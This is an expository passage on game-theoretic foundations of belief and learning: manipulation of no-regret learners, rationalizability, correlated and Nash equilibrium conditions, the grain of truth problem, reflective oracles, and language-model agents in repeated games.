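Kolumbus and Nisan contrast their users with the player in Deng, Schneider and Sivan's *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners* (2019), who chooses each action directly while facing a learning agent. In the matching-pennies variant, suppose the row player plays Top with probability 0.66 in each round. The learner then earns an average of 0.66 × (−1) + 0.34 × 3 = 0.36 per round from Left and 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 from Right. To keep its regret low, it has to play Left in nearly every round. The row player therefore gets about 0.66 × 2 − 0.34 = 0.98 per round, almost five times its equilibrium payoff.

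The row player gains its advantage by committing to a strategy and letting the learner adapt to it. The best payoff available this way, called the Stackelberg payoff, is 1 here. A player that changes its strategy over time might get more from a learner with three or more actions.

The learner can prevent this by keeping its *swap regret* low, which means it couldn't have earned much more by replacing one of its actions with another in every round where it used that action. If we group the rounds by the learner's action, the action in each group must be close to a best response to the other player's average strategy in those rounds. The other player therefore gets about what it would have got by committing to that average strategy, which is at most the Stackelberg payoff. This defence limits the other player's gains, but the row player can still get its 0.98.

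### Which property fails in each case?

| Manipulation | What the estimator gets right | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| TraitorBot exploits the prior | Its probabilities are coherent | A positive probability for the opponent it meets |
| A troll orders the proofs | It updates correctly on true theorems | Estimates that don't depend on the order of proofs |
| An opponent selects the arguments | It respects every proof it receives | A way to allow for how the opponent selected them |
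| A program recognizes a test | It predicts the test correctly | Accuracy about the real game |
| A player shapes what a learner sees | Its record of past play is accurate | An estimate of how others would respond to a different policy |

Coherence prevents none of these manipulations. Requiring accuracy would rule out the mistaken estimates in the first four rows, but we would still need a way to build an estimator that meets this requirement. Even perfect accuracy wouldn't prevent the manipulation in the last row. The learner in the matching-pennies variant can know that its opponent plays Top 66% of the time and choose the best response, but the opponent still gets 0.98 because it chose that frequency in anticipation of the learner's response.

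## What makes a belief about another player rational?

A learner in a repeated game can base its estimates on past play, but a player in a one-shot game may know only the payoffs, with no record of past play and no access to its opponent's code. Game theorists have disagreed since the early 1980s about what such a player should believe about its opponent.

### Kadane and Larkey against Harsanyi

Kadane and Larkey's *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) treats a game as an ordinary decision under uncertainty. Their rule, which Velu and Iyer quote in *Returns-Based Beliefs and The Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), is to maximize expected utility under whatever probabilities the player assigns to the opponent's actions. The opponent's payoffs matter only if they change those probabilities. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker later took a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia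 of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), he compared other agents' acts to chance events and natural disasters, about which an agent simply has degrees of belief.

The game theorist John Harsanyi objected that the rule gives no guidance on choosing the probabilities. Liu and Xiong (2017), in *On the Decision-Theoretic Account of Game Theory with Subjective Probabilities*, quote his complaint that, without such guidance, a player should just do "whatever he thinks best". In his *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), Harsanyi argued that Kadane and Larkey throw away the important information that the players are rational and expect each other to be rational. Sugden (1991) describes the resulting tension in game theory, where a player must treat an opponent's acts as states of nature while recognizing that the opponent reasons in the same way.

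According to Levi's *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium* (1998), Kadane and Larkey held that no standard of Bayesian rationality determines what to believe about other players. They regarded whether an opponent is rational, or thinks the player is rational, as an empirical question, like what the opponent wants. Harsanyi agreed that players don't always expect complete rationality, but he thought a theory of rational play would still help them form reasonable expectations.

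Kadane and Larkey have a strong case in a tournament of programs. Cooperating is never a best response in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so an estimator that assumed every program played a best response would assign probability 0 to CooperateBot cooperating. It would make the same mistake about two FairBots playing each other. Harsanyi's information is about the people who submit the programs. Someone who expects to face FairBot can rationally submit FairBot, because no program gets more than 5 against it. An estimator that can analyse its opponent's code should rely on the code, but it needs another basis for its beliefs if the analysis takes too long.

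Velu and Iyer propose one, which assumes that people choose each action with a probability proportional to its expected payoff. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation pays 4 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and if only one player defects, the defector gets 6 and the other 0.5. An opponent who expects an even chance of cooperation would get 2.25 on average from cooperating and 3.5 from defecting, so the estimated probability that they cooperate is 2.25/5.75, or about 0.39. Velu and Iyer think beliefs like this can explain why people cooperate in experiments. But a player who follows Kadane and Larkey's rule and holds the opponent's choice fixed defects whatever the estimate, as with the payoffs used earlier.

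Beliefs matter more if the game has several rounds. *Subjective Probability and the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986) argues that they can often justify cooperation in such games. Suppose a player faces an opponent for ten rounds with the earlier payoffs of 5, 0, 10 and 2. With probability q, the opponent cooperates until the player defects and then always defects. Otherwise, the opponent defects from the start.

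- **Defecting throughout** earns 10 + 9 × 2 = 28 against the conditional cooperator and 20 against the defector.
- **Cooperating until the last round**, but giving up if the opponent defects, earns 9 × 5 + 10 = 55 against the conditional cooperator and 9 × 2 = 18 against the defector.

Cooperation is worthwhile if q is above 2/29, or about 7%. However, two players who are certain of each other's rationality have an argument, called backward induction, for setting q to 0. Both will defect in the tenth and last round, so nothing they do in the ninth can change that. They will therefore defect in the ninth round too, and so on back to the first.

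Liu and Xiong question this argument with the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to stop or continue, for up to 100 turns. Backward induction implies that the first player should stop at once, but people in experiments seldom do. A player who reaches turn 66 has already seen 65 decisions to continue. Either the players made a mistake each time, or they weren't rational in the sense the argument assumes. Given this evidence, the player may have to give up the belief that the other is rational.

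### A meeting with no agreed place

The main answers to Harsanyi's demand impose increasingly strong conditions on beliefs. A small coordination game shows what each condition allows. Ann and Bob want to meet but can't communicate. Each can go to the café, which they both prefer, or to the library. Bob can also stay at home, which he dislikes, and Ann can look for him there. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff.

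| | Bob: café | Bob: library | Bob: home |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann: café** | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, −1 |
| **Ann: library** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, −1 |
| **Ann: Bob's home** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |

Coherence requires only that Ann's three probabilities are not negative and add up to 1. She could give probability 0.1 to Bob going to the café, 0.1 to him going to the library and 0.8 to him staying at home. The café is worth 0.5 to her, the library 0.2 and Bob's home 2.4, so she goes to his home. Her choice satisfies Kadane and Larkey's rule, but it also illustrates Harsanyi's objection, because Ann can see from the table that Bob has no reason to stay at home.

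### Beliefs that respect rationality

Two 1984 papers, Bernheim's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* and Pearce's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, use the information that Harsanyi wanted players to use. They call an action "rationalizable" if it remains reasonable when the game and the players' rationality are common knowledge, which means that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

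Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, describe rationalizability in steps. An action is justifiable if it is a best response to some belief about the opponent. It is rationalizable if it is a best response to a belief that gives positive probability only to justifiable actions of the opponent, each of which must be justified by a belief of the same kind, and so on without end.

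1. Staying at home gives Bob −1, and either of his other actions gives him at least 0. Ann knows he is rational, so she gives home a probability of 0.
2. Let p be her probability that he goes to the café. The café is worth 5p to her and the library 2(1 − p). The better of the two is always worth at least 10/7, but looking for Bob at home is now worth 0, so she won't do it.
3. Bob can follow this reasoning, so he gives a probability of 0 to Ann coming to his home.

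Rationalizability eliminates nothing else. Ann can go to the café because she expects Bob there, and she can expect him there because he may expect her. The same reasoning supports the library. Rationalizability therefore allows any p from 0 to 1. Ann goes to the café if p is above 2/7 and to the library if it is below.

Kadane and Larkey acknowledged that the chain of beliefs about beliefs might be a problem for their theory. Liu and Xiong give a definition that avoids it. We look for a set of actions for each player in which every action is a best response to some belief that the other player will choose from their own set. Here both players' sets are {café, library}, so we can check them in one step. In a two-player game with finitely many actions, we can find the largest such sets by repeatedly deleting every action that does worse than some other action or mixture of actions, whatever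 the opponent does.

This only partly answers Harsanyi's charge that a player could believe anything, though Liu and Xiong see it as an answer. Ann may be certain that Bob will go to the café while Bob is certain that she will go to the library. Both have followed the definition, but she goes to the café, he goes to the library, and they get 0. Bernheim accepted this kind of result, arguing that rationality alone doesn't require a Nash equilibrium and can't exclude any rationalizable action.

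### A common prior

Ann and Bob's beliefs could disagree because nothing required them to have a common prior. Players have a common prior if all the differences between their probabilities come from differences in their information, as if they had started with the same probabilities and then learned different things.

*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) tried to reconcile the Bayesian and game-theoretic approaches. In the Bayesian view, a player should be able to assign a probability to anything, including another player's choice of strategy. Aumann proved that if the players have a common prior and maximize expected utility in every situation they consider possible, the probabilities of their joint actions form a *correlated equilibrium*. This is a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which no player, knowing only its own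 action, would gain by switching to another.

For example, suppose Ann and Bob each hear a rumour about where people are meeting. The rumours usually agree, and each player goes where the rumour they heard suggests. The common prior gives these probabilities.

| | Bob: café | Bob: library |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: café** | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **Ann: library** | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If Ann hears "café", she puts the probability that Bob goes there at 0.5/0.6 = 5/6, so the café is better. If she hears "library", that probability is 0.1/0.4 = 1/4. The café is then worth 1.25 and the library 1.5, so she goes to the library. The game is symmetric, so Bob has no reason to ignore his rumour either.

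The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Common Knowledge* gives a proof of the theorem that relies on averaging. Several pieces of information might lead Ann to the café. If the café is her best choice given each of them, it is also her best choice on average over all of them. It is therefore still her best choice given only that she is going to the café, which is the condition for a correlated equilibrium.

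Ann's p can still be any number from 0 to 1, but the common prior limits how often the players miss each other. Let a be the probability that both go to the café, d the probability that both go to the library, and b and c the probabilities of the two ways to miss. Following the plan is optimal only if 5a is at least 2b and 2c, and 2d is at least 5b and 5c. So a is at least 0.4 times the larger of b and c, and d is at least 2.5 times it. Their sum a + d is then at least 2.9 times the larger of b and c, and therefore at least 1.45(b + c). Since the four probabilities sum to 1, b + c is at most 1/2.45, or about 41%, whereas rationalizability alone allows it to be 100%.

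The common prior is a strong assumption. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls it controversial and notes that Aumann's claim depends on it. Programmers who write estimators separately have no obvious reason to start from the same probabilities. Without a common prior, each player still acts as part of a correlated equilibrium under its own probabilities, but these may differ between players, and the limit of 41% no longer applies.

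### When beliefs form a Nash equilibrium

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) call a player's probabilities for the other's actions a conjecture. They showed that if both players in a two-player game know the payoffs, each other's rationality and each other's conjectures, the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. "Know" here means giving something probability 1. Neither player has to know that the other knows these things, and they don't need a common prior. Game theorists had often suggested that Nash equilibrium requires common knowledge of the game, the players' rationality or their beliefs.

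In the meeting game, let q be Bob's probability that Ann goes to the café. Neither player expects the other at Bob's home.

- Suppose q is 1. Bob is rational, so he goes to the café. Ann knows his conjecture and his rationality, so p is 1 too.
- If q is 0, the same reasoning leads both to the library, and p is 0.
- Suppose q is between 0 and 1. Bob considers both places possible for Ann. He knows that she is rational and that her conjecture is p, so both places must be best responses to p. This happens only if 5p = 2(1 − p), or p = 2/7. By the same argument about Bob, q is also 2/7.

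The conditions therefore require p and q to be equal, with a value of 0, 2/7 or 1. They exclude the 5/6 and 1/4 from the example with rumours, where neither player knew what the other had heard. When the value is 2/7, neither player has to randomize. Each goes to a definite place, and the probability describes the other player's uncertainty about where that is.

Players who know each other's actions need even less to be in a Nash equilibrium. If each is rational and knows its own payoffs and the other's action, their actions form an equilibrium by definition. Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate this with a coordination game in which one meeting place has a payoff of 2 and the other a payoff of 1. In one situation, both players choose the worse place and know each other's choice, although one of them thinks the other has a 1/2 probability of being irrational.

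A player could know what another player believes by knowing the evidence behind the belief. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a customer buying a car. She knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she knows what the statistics are, so she knows what he expects of her. Programs that read source code could go further and examine each other's estimators, as TraitorBot did, although Binmore's argument implies that they couldn't always calculate the estimators' output.

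The conditions must be stronger with three or more players, because a player may think the others' actions are connected. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, Rowena and Colin play matching pennies while Matt chooses between two bets. Betting West pays Matt 3 if the pennies match and 0 otherwise, and betting East always pays 2.

If Rowena and Colin choose independently, with even odds, West is worth 1.5 and Matt should bet East. But suppose Matt assigns a probability of 3/4 to their choices matching, while giving each of them an even chance of heads. West is then worth 2.25, so he bets West. Everyone agrees on the probability of each player's action, and it is common knowledge that all three are rational. Yet their beliefs about individual players don't form a Nash equilibrium, because in equilibrium the players choose independently. Aumann and Brandenburger prove that, in games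 with more than two players, a common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures rule out such cases, as long as the players also know the payoffs and each other's rationality.

A fair agent needs joint estimates for the same reason. Matt can't choose his bet from separate probabilities for Rowena and Colin. LaVictoire's formula lets him ask about the match because it assigns probabilities to the outcome of a whole game rather than to each player's action.

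Even for two players, the strongest of these conditions doesn't determine which place Ann should expect. Both prefer the café, but beliefs that lead both to the library are just as rational by this standard. Harsanyi wanted a theory that would help players form realistic expectations, but here this condition leaves them with three possibilities.

### A mark as a shared signal

Something outside the payoffs can determine where the players go. Suppose Ann and Bob are programs, each marked blue or brown with equal probability, and both can see both marks. Every estimator predicts that two blue programs will both go to the café, and that both players will go to the library if either is brown.

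A blue program meets blue and brown opponents equally often, so it averages 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5, while a brown program always gets 2. This discrimination satisfies every condition above.

- **Coherence.** For each pair of marks, the estimator gives probability 1 to one place and 0 to the others.
- **Rationalizability.** Both the café and the library are rationalizable.
- **Common prior.** The programs start with the same probabilities for the marks and the actions, and differ only in what they observe. The result is a correlated equilibrium, because no program gains by going elsewhere.
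- **Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions.** Once the marks are visible, each program knows what the other expects and will do. Their beliefs are p = q = 1 or p = q = 0, which are both Nash equilibria.

In the earlier example of the blue and brown agents, discrimination by colour passed a test of accuracy. Here it also passes the standard tests of rational belief about other players. Aumann's theory explicitly allows for it. According to the abstract of his paper, the information that accounts for differences in belief may include a person's experience, upbringing and genetic makeup, and BlueEyedBot would be using eye colour, which is part of genetic makeup.

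A shared signal doesn't have to discriminate between players. If the programs watched a public coin toss and went to the café on heads, every program would get 3.5 on average. The definition of correlated equilibrium allows both the coin and the marks, although only the marks tie the better outcome to particular players.

Requiring a Pareto optimal outcome would exclude the marks when always going to the café gives everyone 5, but not when the players want different things. Liu and Xiong describe a couple who want to spend the evening together, but one prefers a concert and the other a sports event. Say each gets 3 for being together at their favourite, 1 for being together at the other event, and 0 for being apart. If a blue player meets a brown one and both always choose the blue player's favourite, the blue player gets 3 and the brown player gets 1. A coin toss would give each 2 on average.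 But neither event is better for both players, so both are Pareto optimal.

In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, marks don't help players who maximize expected utility while holding the opponent's action fixed, because mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. The blue and brown agents could discriminate in that game only because they followed a threshold rule instead.

To exclude such marks, a definition of fairness would have to restrict the information players may use to coordinate. LaVictoire's definition restricts the questions an agent puts to its estimator, but not the information the estimator uses to answer them. Requiring the estimator's beliefs to be rational, in any of the senses above, doesn't restrict that information either.

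### Does rationality require a single probability?

All these conditions assume that a player assigns one probability to each event. Ann may have no basis for choosing between p = 0.2 and p = 0.5, although she would go to the library if she chose 0.2 and to the café if she chose 0.5. Gilboa (2014) argues in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* that rationality doesn't require her to choose a number.

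Most economists take their standard of rationality from the statistician Leonard Savage. He proved that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms acts as if they were maximizing expected utility under a single probability distribution. Gilboa says that many economic theorists accept that people violate these axioms but still think rational people shouldn't.

Gilboa proposes a different test, under which a decision is irrational for a person if an analysis they could have carried out at the time would make them embarrassed by it. Framing effects are irrational by this test. People who choose differently when the same options are worded differently rarely defend themselves afterwards, and none of Gilboa's students did. Playing chess imperfectly is not irrational by this test, because although logic alone determines the best strategy, nobody can carry out the calculation.

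The chess example also supports the weaker standards for logical uncertainty described earlier. If rationality required players to know every logical truth, everyone would be irrational, and no advice could fix that. On Gilboa's view, a standard is useful if people would want to change their behaviour after learning about it. If Ann understands Savage's axioms and is still not embarrassed to have no single value for p, then lacking one is not irrational for her.

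An alternative is to use a range of probabilities. Suppose Ann thinks p could be anything from 0.1 to 0.6, and judges each option by its worst expected payoff. This is 0.5 for the café and 0.8 for the library, so she prefers the library. She can raise her worst expected payoff by going to the café with probability 2/7 and to the library otherwise, which gives an expected payoff of 10/7 whatever p is. Rothe argues for a similar approach to opponents who may not be rational. He claims that if a player dislikes uncertainty and has neither a theory nor a statistical pattern to predict such an opponent, the rational strategy is to maximize the worst possible payoff.

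A Bayesian can answer that Ann has to act anyway. If she goes to the library, she acts as someone with a p below 2/7 would, so she might as well check whether such a p fits her other choices. Ranges can also make a player miss a guaranteed gain. Suppose someone offers Ann a ticket for 0.45 that pays 1 if Bob goes to the café. It might be worth only 0.10 on average, so she refuses. She then refuses a second ticket for 0.45 that pays 1 if he goes to the library, because it might be worth only 0.40. Together, the tickets would have cost 0.90 and paid 1. A player with a single probability for each place would have bought at least one, because the two probabilities add up to 1 and can't both be below 0.45.

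Ann passes up the gain in this argument because she judges each offer separately. If she considered the two tickets together, her range would give her no reason to refuse. If she didn't expect the second offer, then on Gilboa's view only she can say whether passing up the gain should embarrass her.

He admits that his test depends on feelings that are hard to measure, and that it can count a less intelligent person as rational just because they don't understand the criticism. A program can't feel embarrassed, so we would have to ask whether its author would change the estimator after seeing the analysis, and an author who intended to discriminate would not change it.

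Ranges would also give such an author more freedom. The author could assign every brown program a probability range of 0 to 1 for going to the café, and every blue program a range of 0.9 to 1. No observation could prove the range for brown programs wrong. An agent that maximizes its worst expected payoff would always go to the café to meet a blue program, but would go to the library with probability 5/7 to meet a brown one.

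## Can players learn correct beliefs about each other?

The standards of rational belief don't determine whether Ann should expect Bob at the café or the library. If they faced the same choice every week, she could learn from where he had gone before. But Bob would also be learning from her choices, and each might change plans as a result. Bob's behaviour would then depend partly on Ann's predictions of it.

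### The grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993) that learning can succeed despite this. Their players repeat the same game forever, know their own payoffs and see every action. Each has a prior over the others' strategies. A strategy is a rule that gives a mixed action after every possible history. The players discount future payoffs, update by Bayes' rule and play best responses to their beliefs.

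The theorem needs a condition on the priors. In a working paper with the same title, Kalai and Lehrer (1990) say that a player's beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give positive probability to the strategy the opponent has actually chosen. If every player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, the players eventually predict each other accurately, and their play gets arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. They don't need to know each other's payoffs.

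An example shows why the predictions improve when the opponent doesn't randomize. Suppose A's prior gives the true strategy of its opponent Z a probability of 0.01. After each round, Bayes' rule divides the probability of the true strategy by the probability A had given to the action Z took. If A had given that action a probability of 50% or less, the probability of the true strategy at least doubles. This can happen at most six times, because six doublings take the probability from 0.01 to 0.64 and a seventh would take it above 1. So A can give Z's action a probability of 50% or less in at most six rounds, however long they play.

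### Two learners who never meet

Without a grain of truth, learners that look sensible can fail forever. Suppose that every evening Carol and Dan repeat the earlier choice between a concert, which she prefers, and a sports event, which he prefers. Each still gets 3 for meeting at their own favourite, 1 for meeting at the other event and 0 if they miss each other.

Each assumes that the other goes to the concert with some fixed probability, and at the start considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If Dan has gone to the concert c times in n evenings, Bayes' rule gives Carol an estimate of (c + 1)/(n + 2) for the probability that he goes the next evening. Carol's best response is the concert if this estimate is above 1/4, and Dan's is the sports event if his estimate of the probability that Carol goes to the concert is below 3/4. When the options are equally good, each chooses their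 favourite event.

| Evening | Carol's estimate that Dan goes to the concert | Dan's estimate that Carol goes to the concert | Carol's choice | Dan's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Concert | Sports |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | Concert | Sports |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | Concert | Sports |
| 4 | 1/5 | 4/5 | Sports | Concert |
| 5 | 1/3 | 2/3 | Concert | Sports |

Carol and Dan's choices repeat every four evenings, and they never meet. Their estimates approach 1/4 and 3/4, which are the true long-run frequencies. These frequencies form a Nash equilibrium of the one-evening game, in which each player's expected payoff is 3/4. But Carol and Dan get 0 every evening because neither player's prior includes a strategy that changes over time.

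If we added Dan's four-evening cycle to Carol's prior, she would soon predict it and meet him. He would then see her choose differently and abandon the cycle. Her prior needs to include how Dan responds to a Carol with that prior, and his prior has the same problem.

### Sets of strategies that contain their own best responses

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which each player's prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives positive probability to the other player's actual strategy. The game is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy in the example cooperates until a chosen round, or forever, and defects in every round after that. It also defects forever once the opponent has defected. A player whose prior covers only these strategies always has a best response among them, because defecting is best after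 any defection, and before that the player only has to decide when to start. Two such players therefore each use a strategy that the other's prior covers. They either cooperate forever or both defect forever from some round on.

The example breaks if we add TitForTat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last action. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 0, 10 and 2, a reasonably patient player that is almost certain it faces TitForTat should alternate between defecting and cooperating. This earns 10, 0, 10, 0 and so on, which is slightly better than 5 every round because the larger payoffs come first. But no strategy in the enlarged set alternates against TitForTat, so an opponent with a prior over the set gives this behavior probability 0. We could add the alternating strategy, but we would then have to check the best responses to beliefs that include it. Finding a large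 set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs over that set is called the grain of truth problem.

### Nachbar's impossibility result

John Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997) and his 2005 paper show that, for many games, no set of strategies has all the properties we might want. Wyeth and colleagues list four properties that can't all hold at once.

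- Each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- The set stays the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For every strategy that randomizes, the set contains one that doesn't, and that always picks an action the original takes with at least some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a strategy in the set that is close to a best response.

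Matching pennies illustrates the conflict. Call the player who wants the pennies to match the matcher.

1. Suppose the set contains a strategy s that doesn't randomize and is a best response to the matcher's beliefs.
2. By swapping heads and tails, we get a strategy for the opponent that works out what s will play and plays the opposite. This strategy is in the set too.
3. If the matcher learns to predict this opponent, its best response will win nearly every round.
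4. But s loses every round against this opponent. So either the matcher can't learn to predict it, or s isn't a best response.

If s randomizes, the third property provides a deterministic version, and the opponent can play the opposite of that version. The matcher then keeps losing a fixed share of rounds to an opponent it should be able to predict.

The theorem assumes that no player has an action that is always at least as good as its others. It also assumes that the most a player can guarantee itself with a fixed action is less than it would get by responding optimally to opponents who are trying to keep its payoff down. In matching pennies, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, these amounts are 0 and 1/2. In Carol and Dan's game they are 0 and 3/4, so the theorem applies to both games. It doesn't apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting is always better in a single round, so it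 doesn't rule out the small set above.

One reply is that players don't need to predict what would happen after histories that never occur. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) credits Norman (2022) with showing that players only need accurate predictions along the path they actually follow. But Norman also found that the impossibility remains in some games, including matching pennies, where every player would do badly by fixing an action and letting the others respond to it. Carol and Dan's game isn't one of them, because if Carol committed to the concert, Dan would do best to join her, and she would get 3.

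### When players don't know each other's payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, assume instead that players are perfectly rational but uncertain about each other's payoffs. They show that for some games, such players can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use.

In matching pennies, for example, suppose the matcher gets 1 + e for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails. Only the matcher knows e, a small random number drawn from a continuous range. The opponent's payoffs have a similar random adjustment.

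1. A rational player randomizes only if heads and tails are exactly equally good. If the matcher puts the probability of heads at q, this requires q(1 + e) = 1 − q. For any given q, only one value of e satisfies the equation, and the chance of drawing it is zero.
2. Both players therefore choose a definite side in every round. Suppose for simplicity that they care only about the current round.
3. If the pennies match, the player who wanted them to differ had expected the wrong side, or was almost undecided. If they differ, the same is true of the matcher.
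4. So in every round, at least one player gives the action that happens a probability of about 1/2 or less, although its true probability is 1.

A player that predicts its opponent's behaviour changes its own in response, and the opponent may notice and change in turn. Foster and Young conclude that this feedback makes the predictions substantially wrong in a positive fraction of rounds.

This is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer. Their working paper has a corollary in which players who are uncertain of each other's payoffs eventually play as if they knew them, but the players' beliefs must still contain a grain of truth. A prior can't give positive probability to every value in a continuous range, so the condition fails if payoffs are even slightly random.

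The argument also depends on perfect rationality. A player that accepts a slightly worse action than its best response can randomize whenever heads and tails have nearly equal expected payoffs. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies players of this kind, who test their hypotheses about each other against recent play and replace the ones that fail.

### Adding the reflective oracle

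Leike and colleagues solve the grain of truth problem by giving all players access to the same reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. Their set of strategies contains every strategy that a program can carry out with coin tosses and the oracle, including all computable strategies. It also contains the best responses to beliefs over the set.

1. List all the programs. The oracle treats even those that run forever as if they returned an action, so every program on the list defines a complete strategy.
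2. Give each program a positive weight, such as a higher one for shorter programs, and combine their predictions into a weighted average. A program with the oracle can calculate predictions that serve this purpose, so the prior's overall prediction is itself a strategy in the set.
3. A program can estimate what each action is worth under this prior and, as in a single game, ask the oracle which is better. The resulting best response is therefore in the set too.

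TitForTat no longer causes a problem, because the set contains the alternating response to it, the best responses to beliefs that include that response, and so on. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, states the general result that a Bayesian agent keeps its grain of truth even when its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power.

Nachbar's theorem doesn't rule out this set, because some of the random strategies in the set have no deterministic version. Wyeth and colleagues give an example with two actions, in which a strategy uses the oracle in round t to find what program number t on the list is likely to do, then does the opposite. Every deterministic program on the list therefore acts differently from this strategy in the round that matches the program's number.

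They reply to Foster and Young that the set of strategies is countable, so a prior can give each one positive probability, whereas the payoffs in Foster and Young's argument can be arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also influence the players' beliefs enough to make two actions exactly equally good.

### What the players converge to

If the players know the game, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies. Leike and colleagues stated this in 2016, but Wyeth and colleagues say that the earlier paper did not formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem entirely correctly. They supply a proof and show that the players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care little about future rounds eventually choose heads and tails with roughly equal probability.

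If the players also have to learn the rules of the game, a grain of truth isn't enough. In an example by Leike and colleagues, two Bayesian players don't know that they are playing matching pennies. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the rounds. The other player always chooses heads and wins the remaining third. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But under its prior, each player is almost certain that leaving its own pattern would mean getting nothing forever, so neither tries it. Like the agent that always took the five-dollar bill, they never get evidence about the actions they don't try.

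Leike and colleagues avoid this with Thompson sampling. A player draws one hypothesis about its environment at random, according to its current beliefs, and follows the best strategy for that hypothesis for a number of rounds before drawing again. It sometimes acts on unlikely hypotheses, so it discovers what its other actions do. If all the players use this method, the probability that each player's strategy is close to a best response converges to 1. This holds for any computable game, even if the players start out unaware that other players exist. The players still don't learn what would happen after histories they never reach.

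Leike and colleagues call this solution "purely theoretical". They prove that the strategies, like the oracle, can be limit-computable, but a program can't determine how close its approximations are. Later work by Wyeth and colleagues extends the limit-computable construction from two actions to any finite number and lets the players have different sets of actions, but it does not remove this limitation.

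The players also have to share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for real players, though they speculate that it might be reasonable for members of the same culture.

### Agents that predict their own actions

The players discussed so far keep their beliefs about others separate from their own choices. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead have beliefs about "universes", which include the agent and everything around it. They predict their own actions along with their observations, so an agent's choice can be evidence of what similar agents will do. An agent facing an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma can expect the copy to cooperate if it cooperates.

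The paper introduces two solution concepts for such agents.

- In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself and how its actions are correlated with those of others.
- In an *embedded equilibrium*, the agents' behaviour is optimal given the similarities that really exist between them. The paper proposes this as a counterpart to Nash equilibrium.

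Its main convergence theorem states that agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. The paper satisfies this condition with reflective oracles and a prior that favours universes with short descriptions. Two similar agents take less space to describe than two unrelated ones, so this prior favours universes in which the agents are somewhat similar.

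The theorem doesn't guarantee the objective version. Suppose, for example, that an agent gives probability 0.3 to facing a copy of itself and 0.7 to facing DefectBot, and considers only the current round. Cooperating is worth 0.3 × 5 = 1.5, and defecting is worth 2 against either opponent, so it defects. If its opponent is a copy, both will defect in every round. Mutual defection fits both hypotheses equally well, so the probabilities stay at 0.3 and 0.7, and the agents never discover that they could each get 5 by cooperating.

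A more patient agent might cooperate once to find out whether the other player is a copy. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, this trial is worthwhile whenever the agent's probability that the other player is a copy is above 1/16. Below that threshold, even the patient agent never learns, because it never tries cooperating.

### Sampling a strategy and responding to it

Kang studies a simpler procedure, meant to describe agents based on language models. Such agents choose their outputs partly at random, so Kang doesn't assume that they maximize expected utility exactly. In "posterior-sampling best response", an agent draws one possible strategy for its opponent from its current beliefs and plays a best response to it. This procedure is similar to Thompson sampling, except that its agents know the game.

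If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the loss from relying on one draw is at most the probability that two independent draws would differ. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two strategies, this bound is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. The bound shrinks as the agent becomes more certain.

Kang's convergence result makes three main assumptions.

- The game isn't one of those where Norman's impossibility remains, which excludes matching pennies.
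- Each agent's beliefs give positive probability to everything that can actually happen.
- Each agent chooses from a finite menu of possible opponent strategies. The menu contains the true strategy, and the agent eventually rules out every alternative that would change its best response.

Under these conditions, future play eventually comes arbitrarily close to the play of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. Kang also proves a similar result for agents that observe only their own noisy payoffs and must learn what each outcome is worth. Agents that predict only the opponent's next move can still reach an equilibrium of a single round, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they sustain cooperation that depends on later rewards.

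Kang tested these predictions by having Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open language model, play five repeated games against copies of itself. The agents chose their moves by using the model's ordinary responses, by predicting the opponent's next move and responding to it, or by using posterior-sampling best response. Kang reports that the results agreed with the theory.

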